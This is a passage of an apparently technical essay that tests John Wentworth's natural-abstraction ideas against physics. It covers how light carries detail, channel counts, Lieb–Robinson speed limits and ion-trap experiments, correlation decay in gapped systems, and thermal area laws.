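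Most everyday objects are also too light for gravity to matter. *Higher multipoles of the cow* (Lehmann, 2025), a light-hearted paper, treats the spherical cow of the physicists' old joke as the first term of a multipole expansion and calculates the next terms. They would matter for a spinning cow, which loses energy to gravitational waves only if it isn't perfectly round. But a 700-kilogram cow ten metres away pulls on a person about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ times as hard as the Earth does. Even the monopole term is too weak for a person to notice, let alone the quadrupole, so people recognise cows mostly by the light they reflect.

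## How much does light reveal about its source?

Light is the most obvious problem for the claim that information fades with distance. A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* pointed out that information can travel a long way in a single hop, as when someone sees a star. A person who looks today at a century-old photograph of a star ten light-years away receives information that has crossed ten light-years and 110 years in two hops.

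Wentworth replied that both journeys still have many layers. The light crosses light-years of mostly empty space, where it could weaken or hit something at any point. The photograph could degrade a little, or perish, at any moment in the century. He thinks each journey feels like one hop because every step preserves the information almost perfectly and represents it the same way as the step before.

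This reply is consistent with the theorem, which allows for perfect conservation, but it considerably weakens the case for small summaries. That case relied on most information disappearing over many noisy steps. If starlight goes through countless steps with almost no loss, then many layers don't make the message smaller, and a complicated pattern can arrive as complicated as it left. Another commenter similarly argued that every pixel of their everyday vision counts as information at a distance, yet their model of the world is much smaller than that.

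### Why waves keep their detail

In a static field, the multipole term of order l falls as 1/r^(l+1), so the fine detail fades first. Miller, Kuang and Miller (2023), in *Tunneling escape of waves*, treat the light leaving a body as a sum of spherical waves, each with its own pattern over the sphere. A pattern of order n has roughly n cycles around the circumference. Unlike the static terms, every wave falls in amplitude as 1/r far enough out, whatever its order, and keeps its angular pattern. So the fine patterns are as strong relative to the coarse ones at ten light-years as they were much closer in.

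The energy crossing each square metre falls as 1/r², but the area of a sphere around the source grows as r², so the total stays the same. Light waves in a vacuum also pass through one another practically unchanged, unlike the molecules in a gas, so the pattern isn't scrambled. Each shell of light is a stretched copy of the one before it, which fits Wentworth's remark that every step represents the information in the same way.

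### Detail finer than a wavelength

The light does lose some detail right at the source. Suppose a large flat surface gives off light of wavelength λ in a pattern of stripes that repeats every p metres. If p is longer than λ, the light travels away. If p is shorter, the amplitude at distance x from the surface falls as e^(−κx), where

κ = 2π√(1/p² − 1/λ²).

Physicists call this an *evanescent wave*. For green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres and stripes that repeat every 275 nanometres, the amplitude shrinks by a factor of about 53,000 over the first wavelength from the surface. A probe a few tens of nanometres away could still detect the stripes, but an eye could not see them.

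An infinite flat surface is an idealisation, and Miller and colleagues show that evanescent waves from real bodies do leak out a little. The pattern stretches as the wave expands. Once each cycle is about a wavelength long, the wave begins to travel freely. For a pattern of order n this happens at the *escape radius*,

r = λ√(n(n+1)) / 2π.

Inside that radius the wave fades steeply, which they compare to a quantum particle tunnelling through a barrier. For example, on a sphere with a radius of 2.9 wavelengths, a pattern of order 22 tunnels for about 0.7 wavelengths before escaping. The change from patterns that escape easily to patterns that barely escape is more abrupt for larger bodies.

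The same formula helps explain why static fields lose their detail. The escape radius is proportional to the wavelength, and we can think of a static field as a wave with an infinite wavelength. Its patterns never reach their escape radius, so each order keeps weakening with distance at its own rate.

Miller and colleagues find that, in each of light's two polarisations, about one pattern gets out without tunnelling for every λ²/π of the sphere's area, or about 10¹³ per square metre at 550 nanometres. A star the size of the Sun sends out about 6 × 10³¹, and they all cross any sphere drawn around it, however large. *Bounds on the Coupling Strengths of Communication Channels and Their Information Capacities* (2022) explains that the number depends on a region's surface, not its volume, because the waves at the surface determine the waves inside. Light therefore summarises the star, since there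 are far fewer patterns than particles, but the summary is much more than a few numbers.

Light carries only a small summary of a very small body. When the body's radius is below about 0.225 wavelengths, or 124 nanometres for green light, every electromagnetic wave must tunnel, and only the simplest patterns escape with much strength. Many viruses are smaller than this, so an ordinary light microscope can't show their shape.

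### Counting channels

An eye or a telescope catches only a small patch of the shell of light expanding from a star, and what an observer can learn about the star depends on the size of that patch. Miller (2019), in *Waves, modes, communications and optics*, counts the independent *channels* between two surfaces. Each channel pairs a pattern at the source with a pattern at the receiver, and no channel interferes with another.

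A simple argument gives the number. Two points of light a distance a apart produce interference stripes on a surface at distance d, and the stripes are λd/a apart. The finest stripes come from points at opposite edges of the source, so a receiver of width b catches at most about ab/(λd) of them. Multiplying the counts for width and height gives

N = A₁A₂ / (λ²d²),

where A₁ and A₂ are the areas of the source and the receiver. The formula assumes that both are small compared with the distance between them.

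Miller checked this kind of estimate by calculating how strongly each of many source points affects each of many receiving points. For two parallel lines 48 wavelengths long and 192 wavelengths apart, the one-dimensional version of the formula predicts 12 channels. The calculation gave about 12 channels of nearly equal strength, after which the strength dropped sharply. Fitting more sources and receivers into the same space adds little usable capacity. With nine sources and nine receivers on lines only four wavelengths long, the four strongest channels had 97% of the total strength, and the ninth was about 300 million times weaker than the first.

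The table applies the formula to a human eye with a pupil 4 millimetres wide, for light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres. Each count is for one wavelength and one polarisation.

| Source | Distance | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Painting, one metre square | 3 m | 4.6 million |
| The same painting | 300 m | 460 |
| Cat seen from the side, 0.1 m² | 10 m | 42,000 |
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 2,700 |
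| Star the size of the Sun | 10 light-years | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

For the painting at 3 metres, 4.6 million channels means one for each patch about half a millimetre across. A typical retina is slightly coarser and resolves 1.3 million patches, each about 0.9 millimetres across, though the viewer has to move their eyes to see them all sharply. Both counts are far smaller than the number of atoms in a thin layer of paint this size, around 10²⁵, but far larger than the handful of numbers that describe a gas.

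Moving ten times farther away divides the number of channels by a hundred, and at about 6.4 kilometres only one channel from the painting remains. The commenter who mentioned pixels also noticed that a viewer walking away from a picture keeps losing detail, and suggested asking how many orders of magnitude information travels instead of whether it reaches infinity. The formula gives quite a good answer to that question for light.

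The light still carries the detail that the walker loses. From 300 metres in still, clear air, a telescope 40 centimetres wide would recover all 4.6 million channels, because its larger opening catches parts of the light that miss the eye. No comparable instrument could recover the lost details of a toaster from the air in the next town, because collisions between molecules have scrambled them.

The number of bits light can carry depends on the strength of each channel and the observer's noise, as well as on the number of channels. A bright channel can carry many distinguishable levels, while a faint one can carry hardly any. An observer with very little noise can also use a few channels beyond the main count. *Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics* (2026) explains that the strength of these extra channels often seems to fall exponentially, but that the best possible rate for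 regions of any shape is slower. It also describes recent work on designing imaging systems around the mutual information between an object and a measurement, and calls a sharper link between mutual information and channel counts an especially promising research direction.

### A star as a point

According to *Communication Modes with Large Intelligent Surfaces in the Near Field* (2021), one channel remains usable even when the formula gives almost zero, provided that the receiver's noise is low compared with the signal. The value here, 7 × 10⁻⁹, is tiny because the star's patterns have spread out so thinly. After ten light-years, there is about one pattern for every 1,800 square metres, and a pupil covers about 13 square millimetres. The star looks like a point because its light is practically uniform across an opening that small.

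A single mirror would need to be about 48 metres wide for the count to reach one. Astronomers instead combine telescopes hundreds of metres apart, and have made rough images of a few stars this way. Whether the star appears as a point therefore depends on the observer's equipment.

An observer with only one channel can still record the star's spectrum and how its brightness changes over time, and both can contain a lot of information. An instrument that can separate wavelengths one part in 100,000 apart divides visible light into about 56,000 bands. The amount of light available limits the precision of both measurements. A star like the Sun at ten light-years sends roughly 50,000 visible photons per second into a pupil, so random variation in their number limits a one-second brightness measurement to a precision of about half a percent.

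Astronomers can predict most of a star's spectrum from a few numbers, such as its surface temperature and chemical composition. These numbers are a good low-dimensional summary because frequent collisions in the star's outer layers erased most of the detail before the light left the star, not because the light lost it on the journey.

### Who receives the same picture

The abstraction argument also needs different observers to receive the same information, and light doesn't always provide this. In the AXRP interview, Filan gave the example of a house with two antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth accepted that each signal would be a natural abstraction only within its own beam. He compared this to the speed of a gear, which is available around the gear but not to someone outside the gearbox. He added that in newer versions of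 his theory, he looks for any large patch of the world that shares information with the source, instead of using nested blankets.

This seems like the right way to handle the example, but it narrows the claim about convergence. Two neighbours, one in each beam, could both have excellent summaries of what the house is sending out, yet those summaries could have nothing in common. With static gravity, distant observers in every direction use the same moments.

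Light reveals more about most ordinary objects than about the antennas. A matte painting scatters light from each spot in nearly every direction, so people in different parts of a room receive roughly the same picture. A hemisphere of radius 3 metres in front of the painting has room for about 4.5 million pupils. Most of them would receive enough light from each part of the canvas to determine its colours, which is close to Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition. Given the colours and the lighting, the random arrivals of photons at two different eyes are also nearly independent, which is their mediation condition. The picture is therefore an approximate natural latent, although it isn't one of their examples. It might help explain why different minds agree about what they see, but the picture they agree on has millions of dimensions.

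### Detail that arrives but doesn't matter

Light carries only a small summary of its source when the source is tiny, when the product of the source and detector areas is no larger than about λ²d², or when something along the way, such as fog, scrambles the pattern. Each fog droplet scatters light in a new direction, and after enough scattering the image is lost and only the overall brightness and colour get through. Wentworth's argument works in fog as it does for the toaster, because only a few numbers survive many noisy layers.

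In clear air at everyday distances, none of these conditions holds. A person ten metres from a cat receives detail down to about a millimetre and a half, which is enough to see a tabby's stripes. A mouse close enough to be in danger can probably see them too, but it can ignore them as it flees because they make almost no difference to where the cat will be a second later. Noise may explain why the mouse can ignore the cat's individual hairs, but not why it can ignore the stripes. It could ignore the stripes even if the light lost no information, because what matters is how cats move and what mice need to predict.

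## Does a finite speed of influence make distant regions independent?

The speed of light limits how soon one region can affect another, and Wentworth gave this limit as one of his reasons for thinking that our world has local dynamics. But the limit does not by itself make distant regions independent, because two regions can be correlated even if neither has affected the other.

### Light cones and no signalling

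Suppose two events are separated by a distance Δr and a time Δt. The earlier event can affect the later one only if Δr is no more than cΔt, where c is the speed of light. The events that a given event can affect form its future light cone, and those that can affect it form its past light cone. When Δr is greater than cΔt, the events have *spacelike separation*. Observers moving at different speeds then disagree about which event came first, as Chen, Lucas and Yin (2023) explain in *Speed limits and locality in many-body quantum dynamics*. For some of them, a signal between the events would arrive before it was sent.

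Quantum field theory includes this limit as a rule called *microcausality*. Operators that represent measurements or other actions at spacelike separation commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Suppose Alice does something to her region, represented by an operator U, and Bob measures a quantity B in his. Alice's action replaces B with U†BU in the calculation of Bob's average result, and

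U†BU − B = U†[B, U], where [B, U] = BU − UB.

The bracket is the *commutator*. If it is zero, Bob gets the same statistics whatever Alice does, so she cannot send him a message. Physicists call this *no signalling*.

The limit on the speed of influence holds even if Alice and Bob share an entangled pair of two-level particles that always give matching results. If Alice measures hers and gets 0, Bob will get 0 too. But Bob gets 0 half the time whether or not Alice has measured her particle. Chen, Lucas and Yin point out that the two must compare their results to discover that they match, which they can't do faster than light.

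### A shared past

The cosmic microwave background is a good example of how much two regions can have in common without exchanging signals. This light set out about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and reaches the Earth from every direction. After correcting for the Earth's motion, astronomers find that its temperature is the same across the whole sky to about one part in 100,000, so someone who has measured one patch can predict the temperature of the opposite patch very accurately. Yet in the simplest version of the Big Bang theory, patches more than about two degrees apart on the sky had no time to exchange light before the background was emitted.

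Most cosmologists think that a brief, extremely fast expansion called *inflation* stretched one small, already uniform region over the entire visible sky. If so, the patches are alike because they came from the same region. If inflation did not happen, the universe must have started out nearly uniform. Neither explanation requires anything to travel faster than light. The average temperature accounts for most of what the patches have in common, but the speed of light doesn't explain why that one number is enough.

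In general, screening off two regions that share a past could take far more than one number. If two small regions are one light-second (about 300,000 kilometres) apart, their past light cones overlap only from half a second back, so anything more recent can have affected at most one of them. In classical physics, if any randomness arises independently from place to place, a complete snapshot of one region's past light cone at that moment screens off the two regions. But that snapshot has to include every particle and field in a ball 300,000 kilometres across. For regions twice as far apart, the ball has eight times the volume. A tight blanket around one region would cover less space, but it would have to include its own history, like the walls of Wentworth's box.

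Most of this detail is probably irrelevant in practice. A finite speed of influence gives no reason for that, however, and the cost of the snapshot grows with distance, while the abstraction argument needs distant things to have simpler relationships. (Entanglement also raises the question of whether any record of the past, however complete, could screen off two quantum systems.)

### Speed limits in matter

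Signals usually travel much more slowly than light. Chen, Lucas and Yin give the example of an orchestra, whose music reaches the audience at about a millionth of the speed of light. They add that information carried by particles hopping through a typical solid moves at a thousandth to a hundredth of the speed of light.

In 1972, Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved that quantum systems on a lattice can have a speed limit of their own, even in a theory where light is infinitely fast. Their theorem covers particles at fixed sites, such as the magnetic atoms in a crystal, which interact only with their neighbours and with limited strength. Let A and B be operators at sites a distance d apart, and let A(t) be A after the system has evolved for a time t. Then

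‖[A(t), B]‖ ≤ C e^(−m(d − vt)),

where the left side measures the largest possible size of the commutator, and C, m and v are constants that depend on the interactions but not on d or t. Because of the identity above, this also limits how much an action at one site can change the average result of a measurement at the other.

Inside the cone, where d is less than vt, the bound places no useful limit on the effect. Outside it, the largest possible effect falls exponentially with distance from the cone's edge. In relativity the effect outside the cone is exactly zero, but the difference hardly matters. If C and m are both 1, an effect 100 sites beyond the edge is smaller than 10⁻⁴³, and an observer would have to repeat the experiment roughly 10⁸⁷ times to detect it.

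A single particle on a row of sites shows where the speed limit comes from. Suppose it hops to either neighbour with strength h. Physicists can write its state at time t as a sum of powers of t, in which each extra power allows one more hop. It takes at least r hops to reach a site r places away, so the first term that gets there has size

(ht)ʳ / r! < (eht/r)ʳ.

Once r is greater than eht, the fraction in brackets is less than one, and the term shrinks quickly with distance. When ht is 1, the term is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ at ten sites and 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at twenty. Chen, Lucas and Yin also add up the longer paths that go back and forth, and obtain a speed limit of 2eh. This limit is higher than it needs to be, because the fastest waves in this model travel at 2h.

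With many particles, the same sum includes every sequence of interactions, and there are so many that the sum diverges even at short times. Most of these sequences only rearrange what is inside the region that A has already affected, so they don't help A's influence reach B. Because quantum evolution preserves total probability, the proof can leave out these rearrangements. The remaining terms again count paths from one site to the other, one neighbour at a time.

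For everyday objects, the speed limit doesn't protect independence for long. At a thousandth of the speed of light, influence could cross a metre of solid in about three microseconds. After that, the Lieb–Robinson bound no longer limits how dependent the two ends can be.

### A cone made of atoms

Cheneau, Barmettler and colleagues (2011), in *Light-cone-like spreading of correlations in a quantum many-body system*, reported the first observation of such a cone in a system of interacting quantum particles. They used lasers to hold rubidium atoms in chains of 10 to 18, with one atom per site and sites 532 nanometres apart. At first the barriers between sites were so high that the atoms hardly moved. The repulsion energy U between two atoms at the same site was 40 times the hopping energy J.

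They then lowered the barriers within about 100 microseconds, which reduced the ratio to 9, 7 or 5. Atoms began to hop, leaving one site empty and another with two atoms, and these two defects travelled apart. After a chosen delay, the experimenters froze the atoms in place and used a microscope to see whether each site held an odd or even number of atoms. They averaged over more than 1,000 chains to measure the correlation between sites at each distance.

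The correlation appeared later at larger distances, and its peak moved at a constant speed over separations of two to six sites. The measured speeds were 5.0, 5.6 and 5.0 for ratios of 5, 7 and 9, in units of Ja/ħ, where a is the spacing and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The theoretical model gave a maximum speed of about 6 in the same units.

This result depended on the atoms starting with almost no correlations. *Spreading of correlations in a quenched repulsive and attractive one dimensional lattice* (2016) notes that physicists expect this kind of cone when correlations in the initial state fall exponentially with distance. If the ends of the chain had started out correlated, there would have been correlations outside the cone without any influence breaking the speed limit.

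### Interactions with a longer reach

Lieb and Robinson assumed that only neighbours interact. Many real particles also act on each other at a distance, with an interaction energy that falls as 1/rᵏ. Chen, Lucas and Yin give k = 1 for electric charges, k = 3 for dipoles such as small magnets, and k = 6 for the van der Waals attraction between neutral atoms. Two masses also have k = 1. (The force itself falls one power faster, which gives the familiar inverse-square laws.)

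Whether a speed limit still exists depends on k and the number of dimensions D. The table gives the shortest time in which information can travel a distance r in any system of this kind, ignoring constant factors and arbitrarily small corrections to the exponents.

| Exponent | In three dimensions | Least time to travel a distance r |
|---|---|---|
| k above 2D + 1 | above 7 | Proportional to r |
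| 2D < k ≤ 2D + 1 | 6 to 7 | About r^(k − 2D) |
| D < k ≤ 2D | 3 to 6, including van der Waals | At least about log r |
| k at or below D | 3 or less, including dipoles, charges and masses | No general limit |

Kuwahara and Saito (2019), in *Strictly linear light cones in long-range interacting systems of arbitrary dimensions*, proved the result in the first row. Tran, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *The Lieb-Robinson light cone for power-law interactions*, proved the second-row result for pairwise interactions. They credit the logarithmic limit to Matthew Hastings and Tohru Koma (2005). For k below D, they cite methods for sending information in a time that grows more slowly than any power of the distance.

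The condition k > 2D + 1 seems surprisingly strict, since even the van der Waals attraction doesn't meet it in three dimensions. Kuwahara and Saito explain it with a method for sending one bit. The sender spends a time t copying the bit into every particle that short-range interactions can reach, which is about tᴰ of them. Meanwhile, the receiver prepares an equally large group in an entangled state that adds up all the small influences on its members. There are about t²ᴰ pairs between the two groups. Each pair has a coupling of about 1/rᵏ and acts for a time t, so the total effect is about

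t^(2D+1) / rᵏ.

The receiver can read the bit once this is close to 1, which happens at a distance of about t^((2D+1)/k). If k is less than 2D + 1, that distance grows faster than t. For example, on a row of particles (D = 1) with k = 2, the bit can travel over 30,000 times as far in 1,000 times as long.

Tran and colleagues find that even when long-range interactions have a linear cone, the total possible effect outside it falls only as a power of distance, roughly 1/r^(k − D), instead of exponentially.

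But these are limits on the best possible method. Thermal motion in a stone doesn't copy a bit into billions of atoms and prepare billions more to receive it. *Lieb-Robinson Light Cones in Long-Range Bosonic Systems* (Rubiliani, Shang and Kuwahara, 2026) makes the general point that the fastest protocols need not resemble typical experiments, and that average measures of spreading can give different light cones from worst-case measures. The abstraction argument is about what ordinary processes do to information, so the lack of a worst-case guarantee matters much less for it than it would for someone designing a secure barrier.

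### Breaking the cone with ions

In 2014, two groups tested long-range interactions with rows of trapped, electrically charged atoms. They used lasers to make each atom's internal state, or spin, affect the others, and they could adjust k by changing the lasers or the trap.

In *Non-local propagation of correlations in long-range interacting quantum systems*, Richerme, Gong and colleagues (2014) used 11 ytterbium ions and set k to 0.63, 0.83, 1.00 and 1.19. They started all the spins in the same state, with no correlations, and suddenly switched on the interaction. They measured the spins after different delays, repeating the experiment 4,000 times for each, and recorded how long the correlation between two ions took to reach a fixed level. At the longer ranges, the correlations sped up as they spread and soon passed the speed limit for a similar row with only nearest-neighbour interactions.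 For one type of interaction, the cone widened faster than linearly even at k = 1.19, which no theory at the time predicted. Their computer simulations showed the same behaviour in rows of up to 22 spins.

In *Observation of entanglement propagation in a quantum many-body system*, Jurcevic, Lanyon and colleagues (2014) flipped the middle spin in a row of 15 calcium ions and watched the disturbance spread. At k = 1.41, the disturbance stayed close to the cone for nearest-neighbour interactions. At k = 0.75, distant spins began to respond almost at once, well before that cone would have reached them.

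Both sets of exponents are far below 3, the value needed to guarantee a linear cone on a row. The result at k = 1.41 therefore supports the idea that ordinary disturbances can be much better behaved than the worst case. But the rows had only a dozen or so ions, too few to establish what happens over long distances.

### Putting the field back

None of these theorems sets a maximum speed for influence under Coulomb's or Newton's law. But they treat the interaction as instantaneous, and including the electromagnetic or gravitational field among the variables restores the speed of light as the limit.

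The same correction applies on a small scale to the ion experiments. The lasers couple each ion's spin to the vibrations of the whole chain, and these vibrations pass the effect along, so the spins don't act on one another directly. Jurcevic and colleagues point out that, at the longest ranges, the speed of these acoustic waves limits how fast information can travel. The long-range interaction is a good description only because the waves cross the chain much faster than the spins change. Astronomers can use Newton's law for the planets for much the same reason.

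However, adding a field doesn't automatically bring a system under Lieb and Robinson's theorem, which assumes a limit on the strength of each interaction. Photons belong to a broad class of particles called *bosons*. Any number of bosons can gather in one place, and many together can interact far more strongly than a few.

Rubiliani and colleagues calculate how much this can speed up the spread of information when the bosons also have long-range interactions. In one two-dimensional case with k = 4.8, information can travel a distance that grows as t^6.25, compared with t^1.25 for spins. Their upper limit requires the bosons to start out spread fairly evenly. Without some constraint on the density, there is no general speed limit. For light itself, relativity sets the limit regardless of the number of photons.

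### Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem

Wentworth uses similar reasoning about overlapping cones in his Lightcone Theorem. Unlike the Telephone Theorem, it is exact at a finite distance. He had expected it to hold only approximately.

The theorem starts with an interaction graph and a probability distribution over its variables. It uses a procedure called *Gibbs sampling*, which begins with a state X⁰ drawn from that distribution. Each step picks some variables, no two of them neighbours, and redraws each one at random with probabilities set by its neighbours' current values. This leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so the state Xᵀ after T steps has the same distribution as X⁰. According to the theorem, any sets of variables in Xᵀ that are at least 2T links apart are independent given X⁰.

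The proof compares the real procedure with an imaginary one.

1. Choose a region R, and let the shell be all the variables exactly T links away from it. Any path from R to the variables beyond the shell has to cross it.
2. Imagine that nobody ever redraws the shell. It then keeps its initial values, which are part of X⁰. Given X⁰, the variables inside and outside the shell develop separately and end up independent.
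3. In the real procedure, the shell does change. But the effects of redrawing it spread by only one link per step, so T steps are too few for them to reach R or anything at least 2T links from R. The joint distribution of X⁰, R and those distant variables is therefore the same in both procedures, and the independence carries over.

A commenter suggested a shorter version. Each final value depends on X⁰ and on random draws at most T links away, so two regions 2T apart share no random draws. This is the same argument as the one about two regions one light-second apart, with sampling steps in place of seconds.

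The "light cone" in the theorem therefore describes how influence spreads over the steps of a mathematical sampling procedure, not over physical time, and X⁰ is not an earlier state of the world. The speed of light matters only if it helps determine which variables have an edge between them. If the graph joins every pair, as in the Curie–Weiss magnet or Newton's law without a field, no two variables are more than one link apart, so the theorem has no distant variables to apply to. Another commenter noted that physicists who study how information spreads through quantum systems have related results with real light cones, which is one of the few connections between the two literatures.

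### How small is the initial state?

The most obvious weakness is that X⁰ has as many variables as the system it is supposed to summarise. One commenter objected that the theorem seems to discard only information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth replied that the redrawing destroys much of the information about X⁰ that could have mattered, because noise almost always wipes it out. He therefore wants to keep only the part of X⁰ that still affects the probabilities of Xᵀ. He hopes this part will be much smaller than X⁰, but he lists approximating it well and representing it efficiently as open problems.

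The row of beads joined by springs is simple enough to test this. Suppose someone takes 1,000 beads and redraws the odd-numbered and even-numbered ones in turn for 100 steps. Each redrawn bead takes the average height of its two neighbours plus some noise. The averaging smooths out fine detail, so a pattern that repeats every ten beads shrinks by a factor of more than a billion, while one that repeats every 1,000 beads shrinks by only 0.2%. After the 100 steps, only 37 independent patterns keep more than half their original size, and the final heights contain about 50 bits of information about X⁰.

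This supports Wentworth's reply, although the exact summary still takes 500 numbers because no pattern disappears completely. Doubling the length of the row roughly doubles the number of surviving patterns, and so the size of the approximate summary. That summary is much larger than necessary for any two separate stretches of the row, since the height of one bead between them is enough to screen them off. But the same summary works for every set of regions at least 200 beads apart.

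The reply also depends on the noise. In the row of memory cells that copy a million bits perfectly, each cell always matches its neighbours, so redrawing a cell never changes it. The Lightcone Theorem still holds for that row, but Xᵀ is identical to X⁰ after any number of steps, so the summary is a million bits long.

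## When do correlations fade quickly?

A limit on how fast influence travels doesn't remove correlations that distant regions already have. To prove that correlations fade with distance, physicists must assume something more about the system, most commonly that it has an energy gap or that it is warm.

### Energy gaps

The *ground state* of a quantum system is its lowest-energy state, which the system approaches as it cools towards absolute zero. Measurements on a ground state can still give random results, so its distant parts can be correlated. The *energy gap* is the difference between the lowest energy and the next lowest. A system is *gapped* if this difference stays above some fixed positive value however large the system is.

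The row of beads joined by springs has no such gap. The longer the row, the more slowly its slowest wave vibrates, and in quantum mechanics a slower vibration takes less energy to start. If a weak extra spring ties each bead to its own resting place, no wave can vibrate more slowly than those springs allow, and the row becomes gapped. The extra springs account for the difference between the diagonal entries 1.80 and 1.81 in the two coupling matrices compared earlier. In the gapped row's ground state, the correlation between distant beads falls by about 10% per bead.

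Hastings and Koma, in *Spectral Gap and Exponential Decay of Correlations*, prove the general version, which physicists had long believed without a proof. Their theorem covers systems on a grid with a limited number of states per site and interactions that fade exponentially with distance. If A and B are measurements at places a distance r apart, and angle brackets stand for average results in a unique ground state, then

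|⟨AB⟩ − ⟨A⟩⟨B⟩| ≤ C e^(−r/ξ), with ξ = (1 + 2v/ΔE)/μ.

Here ΔE is the gap, μ is the rate at which the interactions fade, v is the Lieb–Robinson speed limit, ξ is the *correlation length*, and C doesn't depend on r. The units set Planck's constant to 2π. If μ and v are both 1, a gap of 1 gives a correlation length of 3 sites, and a gap of 0.01 gives 201. At a distance of 100 sites, the exponential factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the larger gap and 0.6 with the smaller one.

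The proof uses the speed limit to show that correlations between distant points are small. Disturbing the ground state at A produces vibrations with a frequency of at least ΔE. Because of this minimum frequency, averaging the commutator of A(t) and B over time with suitable weights isolates the correlation between A and B. The larger the gap, the shorter the time needed for this average. If B is too far away for influence from A to reach it in that time, the commutator stays almost zero, so the correlation is almost zero too.

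When a system has several ground states, correlations need not fade with distance. Suppose the spins of a magnet all point up or all point down, and nobody knows which. Any two spins are then perfectly correlated, however far apart they are. Hastings and Koma's bound applies only to the correlation that remains after subtracting the part that comes from the set of ground states. In this magnet, the subtracted part amounts to one bit, the direction of the spins. That bit is also the approximate natural latent of the cold Curie–Weiss magnet, so the bound leaves out the kind of information that makes a good summary.

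### Entanglement and area

Correlations between pairs of small measurements don't show how much two large regions have in common. For a system in its ground state, physicists often measure this by *entanglement entropy*. Even if the state of the whole is known exactly, the best description of one region is usually a list of possible states with probabilities pᵢ. The entropy of the region is

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

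If the region contains one particle from an entangled pair that always gives matching results, each result has probability ½ and the entropy is one bit. A hundred such pairs split across the boundary give 100 bits. *Many body physics from a quantum information perspective* (2010) notes that the quantum version of mutual information, S(A) + S(B) − S(AB), is twice the entanglement entropy when the state of the whole is known exactly. Each such pair therefore has two bits of mutual information, while two coins can have at most one.

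In a typical state of a large grid, the entropy of a region is nearly proportional to its volume. A ground state obeys an *area law* if the entropy grows only in proportion to the region's boundary. *Quantum Information Meets Quantum Matter* (2015) gives an intuitive reason to expect this in gapped systems: interactions create quantum correlations, and only interactions near the boundary link the inside to the outside.

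For a row of spins, the boundary of an interval is its two ends, so an area law means that the interval's entropy stays below a constant however long the interval is. Hastings proved this for all gapped rows with local interactions in *An Area Law for One Dimensional Quantum Systems* (2007), with a constant that grows exponentially with the correlation length. Gottesman and Hastings wrote in *Entanglement vs. gap for one-dimensional spin systems* (2009) that the known examples had much less entanglement, only about log(1/ΔE), where ΔE is the energy gap.

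Hastings also proved that a *matrix product state* can approximate such a ground state. This description passes only a limited number of alternatives, D, from each site to the next. If D is 100, everything the left half of the row contributes to predictions about the right half fits in a system with 100 levels, or fewer than seven two-level particles. For a given accuracy at one cut, D doesn't have to grow with the length of the row. So in one dimension, a gap gives something close to a low-dimensional summary.

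The area law is much harder to prove on grids with two or more dimensions. Kuwahara (2026), in *The Rényi area law conjecture is false below α=1 in high dimensions*, describes deriving it from the gap alone as a long-standing open problem. Researchers have come close for systems whose ground state minimises every local energy term at once, and have other proofs that need extra assumptions. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released an AI-written manuscript with a claimed proof for gapped systems on a two-dimensional square grid. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reports that the manuscript has not been peer reviewed or formally checked by computer, and that some of its estimates work only by a small margin. Kuwahara calls it a proposed proof. Even if it is correct, the problem remains open in three dimensions.

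The area law also seems to depend on the geometry of the grid. According to *Spectral Small-Incremental-Entangling* (2025), Aharonov and colleagues showed that without a grid, a gap does not guarantee that a weak link between two groups of particles limits their entanglement.

Kuwahara's own result concerns the Rényi entropy,

S_α = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α),

which gives more weight to unlikely states when α is below 1. He constructs gapped systems in two or more dimensions that obey the ordinary area law while their Rényi entropy grows with volume. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a region is almost always in one state, but with probability 10⁻¹² it is in one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely others. Its ordinary entropy is about a billionth of a bit, while its Rényi entropy at α = ½ is about 960 bits. An exact summary of such a region would have to be enormous, but an observer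 who tolerates one error in a trillion could ignore nearly all of it.

### Warm matter

Everyday objects are not in their ground states. Most aren't gapped either, because a large enough block of any solid can carry sound waves of very low energy. A better model is the *thermal state*, in which the probability of a state of energy E is proportional to e^(−bE), where b is the inverse temperature, as in the Curie–Weiss magnet.

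Thermal states obey an area law in any number of dimensions. Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues (2007) proved this in *Area laws in quantum systems* for the mutual information between a region A and its surroundings B. The proof is short. The energy is H_A + H_B + H_∂, where H_∂ contains the interactions that cross the boundary. The thermal state ρ has the lowest possible *free energy*, which is the average energy minus the entropy (in nats) divided by b. We can compare ρ with the product state ρ_A ⊗ ρ_B, in which each side has the same state as in ρ but the two sides are uncorrelated.

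1. The averages of H_A and H_B are the same in both states, because each depends on only one side.
2. The entropy of the product state is higher by exactly the mutual information I(A;B).
3. Since the free energy of ρ can't be higher than that of the product state, I(A;B) is at most b times the difference between the two averages of H_∂.

If ‖H_∂‖ is the largest size that the boundary energy can have, each average lies between −‖H_∂‖ and ‖H_∂‖, so

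I(A;B) ≤ 2b‖H_∂‖.

*Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) points out that this bound needs no energy gap and holds at any positive temperature. If interactions have limited strength and range, the right-hand side of the bound grows at most in proportion to the size of the boundary.

The proof doesn't use the shape of the interaction graph, so it holds even when everything interacts with everything else, but the bound is then very large. For two halves of a Curie–Weiss magnet with 10²⁴ spins at bJ = 0.5, the bound is about 4 × 10²³ bits, while the halves share only 0.085 bits. Only sparse interaction guarantees that the bound is small compared with the volume.

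The bound also weakens as the system cools. Wolf and colleagues show that, in classical systems, the number of variables at the boundary limits the mutual information at every temperature. For example, a boundary of spins with values ±1 can carry at most one bit per spin. In quantum systems, the mutual information can keep growing as the temperature falls. *Thermal Area Law for Lattice Bosons* (2022) cites a row of spins in which it grows at least as fast as b^(1/5).

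However, the bound limits how much two adjacent regions share, not how quickly correlations fade between more distant regions. *Quantum many-body systems in thermal equilibrium* (2022) notes that a bound this general cannot be used to detect phase transitions. The bound applies equally to a magnet with aligned spins and to the same magnet when it is hot and disordered, and its correlations fade quickly. For rows of quantum spins, *Exponential decay of mutual information for Gibbs states of local Hamiltonians* (2021) proves that mutual information falls exponentially with distance at any positive temperature.

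### Screening off in thermal states

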